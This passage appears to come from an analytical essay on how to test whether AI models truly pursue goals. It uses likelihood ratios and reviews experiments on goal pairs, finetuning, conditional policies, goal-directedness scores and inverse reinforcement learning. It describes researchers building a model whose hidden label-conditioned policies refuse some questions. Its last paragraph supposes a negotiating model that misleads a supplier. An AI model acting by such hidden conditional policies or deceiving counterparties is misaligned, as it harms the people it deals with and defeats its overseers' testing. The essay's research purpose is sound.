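A developer could remove every text about games in which the usual winner loses, retrain the model, and test it on reversed tic-tac-toe. The developer would first have to decide which texts count. Rules for misère Nim clearly do, but a golf report, where the lowest score wins, and a story about a boy who loses a race on purpose are less clear cases.

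## Which kind of novelty a goal attribution must predict

To check a claim about a goal, a tester should change the things on which the goal and its rivals predict different behavior. Take an invented language model that books flights. On every route so far, a budget airline has had the lowest fare, and the model has always booked it. At least three hypotheses fit this record:

- Goal: the model tries to pay as little as possible.
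- Habit: it learned in training to book the budget airline.
- Text: it continues the exchange as similar documents in its training data do, and in those documents people who ask for a cheap flight usually end up on the budget airline.

If the text hypothesis is right, the tone and genre of the prompt should affect the model's behavior, because they change which documents the prompt resembles. Arghal and colleagues suggested this kind of explanation for their agent's detours to useless keys.

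### How much one result can show

A result favors whichever hypothesis made it more probable. The likelihood ratio of a result, for goal against habit, is

P(result | goal) / P(result | habit).

To get the odds after a test, multiply the odds before it by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Here are some invented probabilities that the model books the cheapest option, with the likelihood ratios if it does:

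| Test | Goal | Habit | Text | Goal against habit | Goal against text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer writes a formal letter instead of a chat message | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.3 |
| The customer needs a flight and a hotel, with separate prices | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.3 |
| A rival airline sells a flight and hotel together for less | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| A baggage fee makes the budget airline dearer than a rival | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 9 | 3 |

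Suppose a tester initially thinks habit is four times as likely as the goal, so the odds in favor of the goal are 1 to 4. If the model handles the formal letter correctly, the odds stay the same, and they would even after a thousand more such letters. If it switches airlines because of the baggage fee, the odds rise to 9 to 4. If it books the budget airline anyway, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, and the odds fall to 1 to 36.

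The two tests with hotels differ in the same way as the two matches that combined tic-tac-toe with Nim. When the prices are separate, a habit for flights and a habit for hotels are enough, so success doesn't favor the goal over the habits. With the package, the parts interact, and the old habits lead to the wrong choice because the cheapest flight is no longer part of the cheapest trip. Combinations can also be harder, which is why the goal predicts success with probability 0.8 rather than 0.9.

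The ratios multiply only if the tests are independent given each hypothesis. Repeating the baggage-fee test ten times doesn't give a ratio of 9¹⁰, because a slightly different habit, such as booking the lowest number on the page, would pass every time. The tester could separate that habit from the goal by moving the fee to a footnote, so that the lowest number no longer belongs to the cheapest flight.

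A goal attribution adds something to a description of past behavior only if it predicts, before the test, what the model will do when the familiar response is wrong. A test usually needs structural novelty to create such a case.

### The same room with a different goal

In *EVOKE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran almost exactly this test on models that play ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. They built 812 pairs of goals from 134 games that the models hadn't trained on. The two goals in a pair share the same room, history and available actions, but no action makes progress toward both. A model gets a pair right only if its top-ranked action is correct for each goal. A model that follows a habit regardless of the goal picks the same action both times, so it can never get a pair right. Random choice gets 0.3 percent of pairs right.

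The experiment began with a small Qwen2.5 model finetuned on successful playthroughs. It completed 60.4 percent of the unseen games but got only 19.5 percent of the pairs right. In more than half of its errors, it chose the action that was right for the other goal. Much of its success came from doing what people usually do in a given situation, so someone who looked only at completed games might have wrongly concluded that it pursued whatever goal the prompt gave it.

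Guo and colleagues then trained the model to rank the same actions under different goals. It completed 91.8 percent of the unseen games and chose the other goal's action in only 6.4 percent of decisions. When they trained it to imitate the right actions for the same goals, without ranking them above the wrong ones, it did nearly as well on familiar games but completed only 84.3 percent of the unseen ones.

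### Rules that agree in training

Training examples can likewise fit two rules equally well. In 2026, researchers finetuned a large Qwen model that already followed tags specifying which language to answer in. Every training tag named English, so "follow the tag" and "always answer in English" predicted the same behavior on every example. After finetuning on English answers written by another model, the Qwen model answered in English even when the tag named Spanish.

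More variety in training helped only when it made the rules give different outputs. When the training tags named English, French or German at random, the model later followed a tag that named Spanish. When they named English, British English or Scottish English, it wrote some form of English regardless of the tag. The results were also hard to predict. When every training tag named Spanish, the model still followed a tag for English, perhaps because it had already trained on much more English.

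These experiments also show that a test result may no longer hold after a model is finetuned. The model would have passed a test with a Spanish tag before finetuning and failed it afterward, although its behavior on the training prompts hardly changed.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which they could watch one rule replace another. They finetuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on school science questions, each preceded by the label A or B. Half of the training answers began "I am Alice". Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B. The other half came from Bob, who does the opposite. After finetuning, the model answered as Alice or Bob about equally often.

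They then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and its accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero. Training on B instead had the opposite effect.

A short calculation explains why. Treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has weight wᵢ and earns an average reward rᵢ in training. Let R be the average reward of the whole mixture. Write each weight as

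wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ).

If training adjusts the numbers η to raise R as steeply as possible, then

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R).

Policies that earn less than the maximum eventually lose all their weight. Two policies that both earn the maximum have the same value of rᵢ − R, so the one with the larger weight keeps increasing its lead. Training rewards are the same for a policy that answers correctly everywhere and one that does so only under label A, so in this simple model the outcome depends on which had more weight at the start.

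Barzdukas and colleagues also tried a version with years as labels. They created three policies that answer questions dated up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. Training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions fixed the refusals for each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. A developer who tested only on the latest year would have seen steady improvement.

These experiments are artificial because the researchers put the conflicting policies into the model themselves and didn't include one that answers under every label. The results show that a model can behave like this, but not how often ordinary training produces such models.

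### When new wording is enough to refute a goal

The labels in the Alice and Bob experiment are surface features, since the questions are identical under both. The claim that the trained model tries to answer science questions correctly therefore predicts about the same accuracy under each label. The measured accuracies of 0.63 and zero refute it. One could defend the claim by adding that the model treats label B as an order to refuse, but that makes it a different claim, which would need a separate test.

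Success on a surface test barely supports a goal, because many rival explanations also predict it, but failure can count heavily against a goal that is not supposed to depend on wording. In the flight example, failure with the formal letter has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.3 for goal against text, so the odds of goal against text fall to a third. The same failure doesn't change the odds of goal against habit, because both predicted success.

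The tester has to make sure that only the wording changes. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports an experiment in which 45 models faced 20 choices between two reasonable options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. Sometimes the question was neutral, and sometimes it sought agreement by asking whether Luna was the better choice, "right?" The effect on how often a model endorsed an option ranged from a rise of 32 percentage points to a fall of 32. If a model had a stable preference for Luna, its answer should stay the same, so large shifts count against such a preference. But the added "right?" also signals what the user wants to hear, which gives a model that aims to please a reason to respond to it.

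The option-order effect Bin Tareaf found is cleaner evidence because the order carried no information about the payoffs or anyone's wishes.

### Failure may only show inability

A model that keeps booking the budget airline after the fee goes up might want to save money but be unable to add up the costs. This weakens the evidence from a failure. Suppose there is an even chance that the model can't do the sum, and that without this ability it finds the cheapest flight only 10 percent of the time. The goal then predicts success with probability

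0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

A failure now has a ratio of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, up from 1/9, so the tester has learned very little. Measuring the ability separately fixes this.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this with simulated blocks. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy, so it needs several to get a good estimate. The researchers first gave each model the simpler job of estimating one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall a tower the model would build if it estimated every block that well and picked the two that seemed tallest. Their score is

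(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

If random towers average 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds 16.5 cm, the score is 0.5. A model that is bad at building can still score 1 if its tower is as tall as its abilities allow.

Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, scored below 1 on this task. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In a task with two towers, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure more, and started building without measuring again. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

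The score depends on the assumption that models try hardest on the small task, and it covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short, so a low score for building towers could reflect a strong competing tendency to finish quickly. A failure therefore doesn't show which other goal or habit caused it, even after accounting for ability.

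The experiments on habits have their own controls. Alice and Bob face the same questions, so the model's zero on label B can't be due to the questions' difficulty. Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict what an action would do, such as whether it would leave a cup clean, from a model's internal activity before the action. They tested the classifiers on cases where the same action could have different results. Accuracy was above 97 percent, even for the Qwen model before any training on the game, compared with 65 to 68 percent for the same network with random weights. The model's activity therefore contained the information, but this doesn't prove that the model could use it to decide.

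### A known goal with unknown beliefs

An agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs as well as its goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved that an observer who knows the goal may still be able to predict little of that behaviour.

A structural causal model describes the environment. It has observed variables, such as a patient's blood pressure, and hidden variables with a probability distribution. Each observed variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other observed variables and the hidden ones. An intervention forces a variable to take a fixed value. To calculate the effects, one replaces that variable's equation with the fixed value and keeps the other equations.

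The agent has a structural causal model, which represents its beliefs, and chooses the action that best serves its goal according to this model. The agent is "grounded" in an environment if, for every action, its model gives the same probabilities as the environment. The observer sees what happens after each action but can't see the agent's model. After someone changes the environment, the agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action because some alternative is better according to every internal model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all actions but one.

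Bellot and colleagues' example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 and whose goal is for patients to do well. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works. Then its patients start taking a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at level 1.

The table shows two internal models the AI could have. Each pair of numbers gives the result of treatment 0, then the result of treatment 1, where 1 is a good outcome.

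| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual results | With the drug, by model A | With the drug, by model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Success rate | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models fit all the observations. They agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1, but differ on the other three types because nobody has seen those patients at that level. With the drug, treatments 0 and 1 score 0.2 and 0.8 under model A, so an AI with this model would choose treatment 1. Under model B they score 0.8 and 0.4, so an AI with that model would choose treatment 0. An observer who knows exactly what the AI wants, but not which model it has, therefore can't predict its choice.

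How much the observer can predict depends on how common the new situation was before. Let p be the share of patients who already had level 1, and let k be the advantage of treatment 1 among those patients, counted as a share of all patients. Here p = 0.4, and k = 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The remaining patients, a share of 1 − p, could all do better with either treatment. So the AI may believe that the overall advantage of treatment 1 is anywhere from

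k − (1 − p) to k + (1 − p),

which is −0.4 to 0.8. If 90 percent of patients had already had level 1, with the same k, the range would be 0.1 to 0.3, and the observer could rule out treatment 0.

Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range if the agent is grounded in all of them. Vaguely warning the agent of a change doesn't help. If the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, the observer can't rule out either treatment, however much past behavior they have seen.

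The range widens if the AI has learned a proxy for the intended goal. If the proxy is a measure of health that is good in at least 90 percent of the cases where the real measure is good, the lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.64. With no known link between the two measures, past behavior is no guide, and the lowest possible advantage falls to −1.

### Testing the goal and not the beliefs

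Therefore, the less past behavior constrains prediction, the more an observer learns from a structural test. If nearly all patients already had the new blood pressure, the observer could calculate the AI's choice from its goal and its record, but if few did, the observer would have to run a test to find out.

But the result may then be evidence about beliefs more than about the goal. Suppose the AI is equally likely to have model A or model B. The goal predicts treatment 1 with probability 0.5, while a habit of giving treatment 1, which worked best before, might predict it with probability 0.9. If the AI switches to treatment 0, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.1, or 5, in favor of the goal. If it stays with treatment 1, the ratio is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, the same weak result as when the tester wasn't sure that the booking model could add.

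A tester can get a sharper prediction by telling the AI how the treatments work with the new drug, just as a player of reversed tic-tac-toe learns the new rule before the game. The tester can also ask the AI for its estimates before it chooses. If it gives 0.8 and 0.4, the goal predicts treatment 0, perhaps with probability 0.9, and the likelihood ratio favoring the goal over the habit is 9. This works only if the AI's stated estimates guide its choices.

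Varying the goal can also reveal beliefs. In 2025, Jonathan Richens and others proved that an agent competent at a rich enough set of multi-step goals must contain a model of its world, and that an observer could recover this model from the agent's choices. Guo and colleagues based their method on this theorem.

Bellot and colleagues assume that some causal model tracks the agent's behavior and that the agent does what is best according to it. They don't claim that an AI literally reasons this way. An agent that acts out of habit would violate the assumption, so their bounds can't be used to show that an agent has a goal.

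### Known surroundings with an unknown goal

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the opposite case, where the agent understands its surroundings and the observer wants to find out the agent's goal. They assume that the goal is a reward for each state the agent can be in, which excludes goals that reward the agent for whatever actions it takes.

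No experiment can remove all uncertainty about an agent's rewards. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change how the agent acts, and equal rewards everywhere are consistent with any behavior. Amin and Singh regard the uncertainty about doubling or adding as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents, and focus on uncertainty that further experiments can remove.

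In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or square y has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it when this adds no steps. Moving the walls separates the two hypotheses. In one new maze, the agent's route reveals that y is rewarding. In another, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows how it weighs the larger reward at x against the nearer one at y.

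Each maze gives the observer a set of possible rewards, and the true reward must be in every set. Rewording a maze's description doesn't help narrow down the reward, because the same moves still lead to the same squares and the set stays the same.

An observer who can rearrange the environment at will needs few experiments to determine an agent's rewards. The observer first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time. For every other state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The value of staying can be calculated from the chance of the worst state that makes the agent indifferent between the two options. Each such experiment halves the remaining uncertainty for all states at once. With 100 states, about 21 experiments would determine every reward to within 1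 percent of the full range.

Real testers have less control. Amin and Singh simulated an observer who could only put up walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where one square had a reward of 10 and five others a reward of 1. With a single maze, the best method they tried had an error of more than 5. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which an observer can determine the rewards of two expert agents, up to a constant, by watching them pursue the same goal in sufficiently different environments.

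These results assume an agent that acts optimally and has the same goal in every environment. Someone testing a language model usually knows neither its goal nor its beliefs, and has no guarantee that it acts optimally. The practical lesson is therefore more modest. One well-chosen change to the consequences of actions can rule out goals that no amount of observation in the original setting could.

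### Better than random is a low bar

The score that *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes, maximum entropy goal-directedness, depends on how well a goal predicts behavior. In the paper's simplest example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each level of success the mouse could have, find the most random behavior that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond the goal and how well it does.
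2. Pick the level that best predicts what the mouse actually does. Here it is 80 percent, and the average natural logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
3. Subtract the figure for guessing at random, ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

The score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions.

The score is the average logarithm of a likelihood ratio that compares the goal hypothesis with random behavior. For the perfect mouse, each move doubles the odds of the goal against randomness, so ten moves multiply them by 1,024. But a mouse with a fixed habit of turning toward the smell of cheese gets the same score, and a lookup table for tic-tac-toe scores as high as a player who calculates the same moves. The score measures how well a goal fits behavior in the situations observed. The paper warns that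 the score can change when the situations do, and suggests that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones.

The score also depends on which variables the goal may refer to. If a goal may refer to the agent's own actions, as in Shah's construction, it can fit any agent that acts predictably, and that agent gets the maximum score. The paper therefore advises against measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes. A tester has to measure it with respect to something the text affects, such as the price the customer pays.

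### This cheese or any cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. They argue that such a measurement shows only how well a modeling framework fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

One of their examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for it. This seems more like a problem with the test than, as they take it, a problem with the definition. Attributing the goal of getting cheese to the mouse predicts no particular behavior in that grid, so every behavior correctly scores zero as evidence for the goal.

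Their point about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, it might want to eat the cheese now or just to have it, and it might or might not chase a replacement. Adding a condition to any goal gives a narrower goal, and the two may predict the same behaviour in every situation so far. They also note that real agents respond to each other. If two mice are after the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

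Each question about cheese proposes a structural test, though. If we swap the piece of cheese for another, "wants this piece" and "wants any cheese" predict different behavior. No finite series of tests can exclude every narrower goal that someone might think of later. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that there may be no single correct description of a system's goal, and that several descriptions can predict well, each in its own context.

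Anyone can still check which of two descriptions predicts better if a tester writes down what each predicts before changing the fee or the maze. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to treating these measures as useful tools, as long as researchers state the assumptions behind them.

How precisely to describe a goal depends on what someone wants to predict. For a customer who books ordinary flights, it may be enough to know that the model looks for low prices. A company that plans to let it negotiate contracts also needs to know whether it tries to reduce the total cost or the amount on the invoice, and whether it would mislead a supplier to lower that amount. These different goals may always have led to the same choices when the model booked flights.
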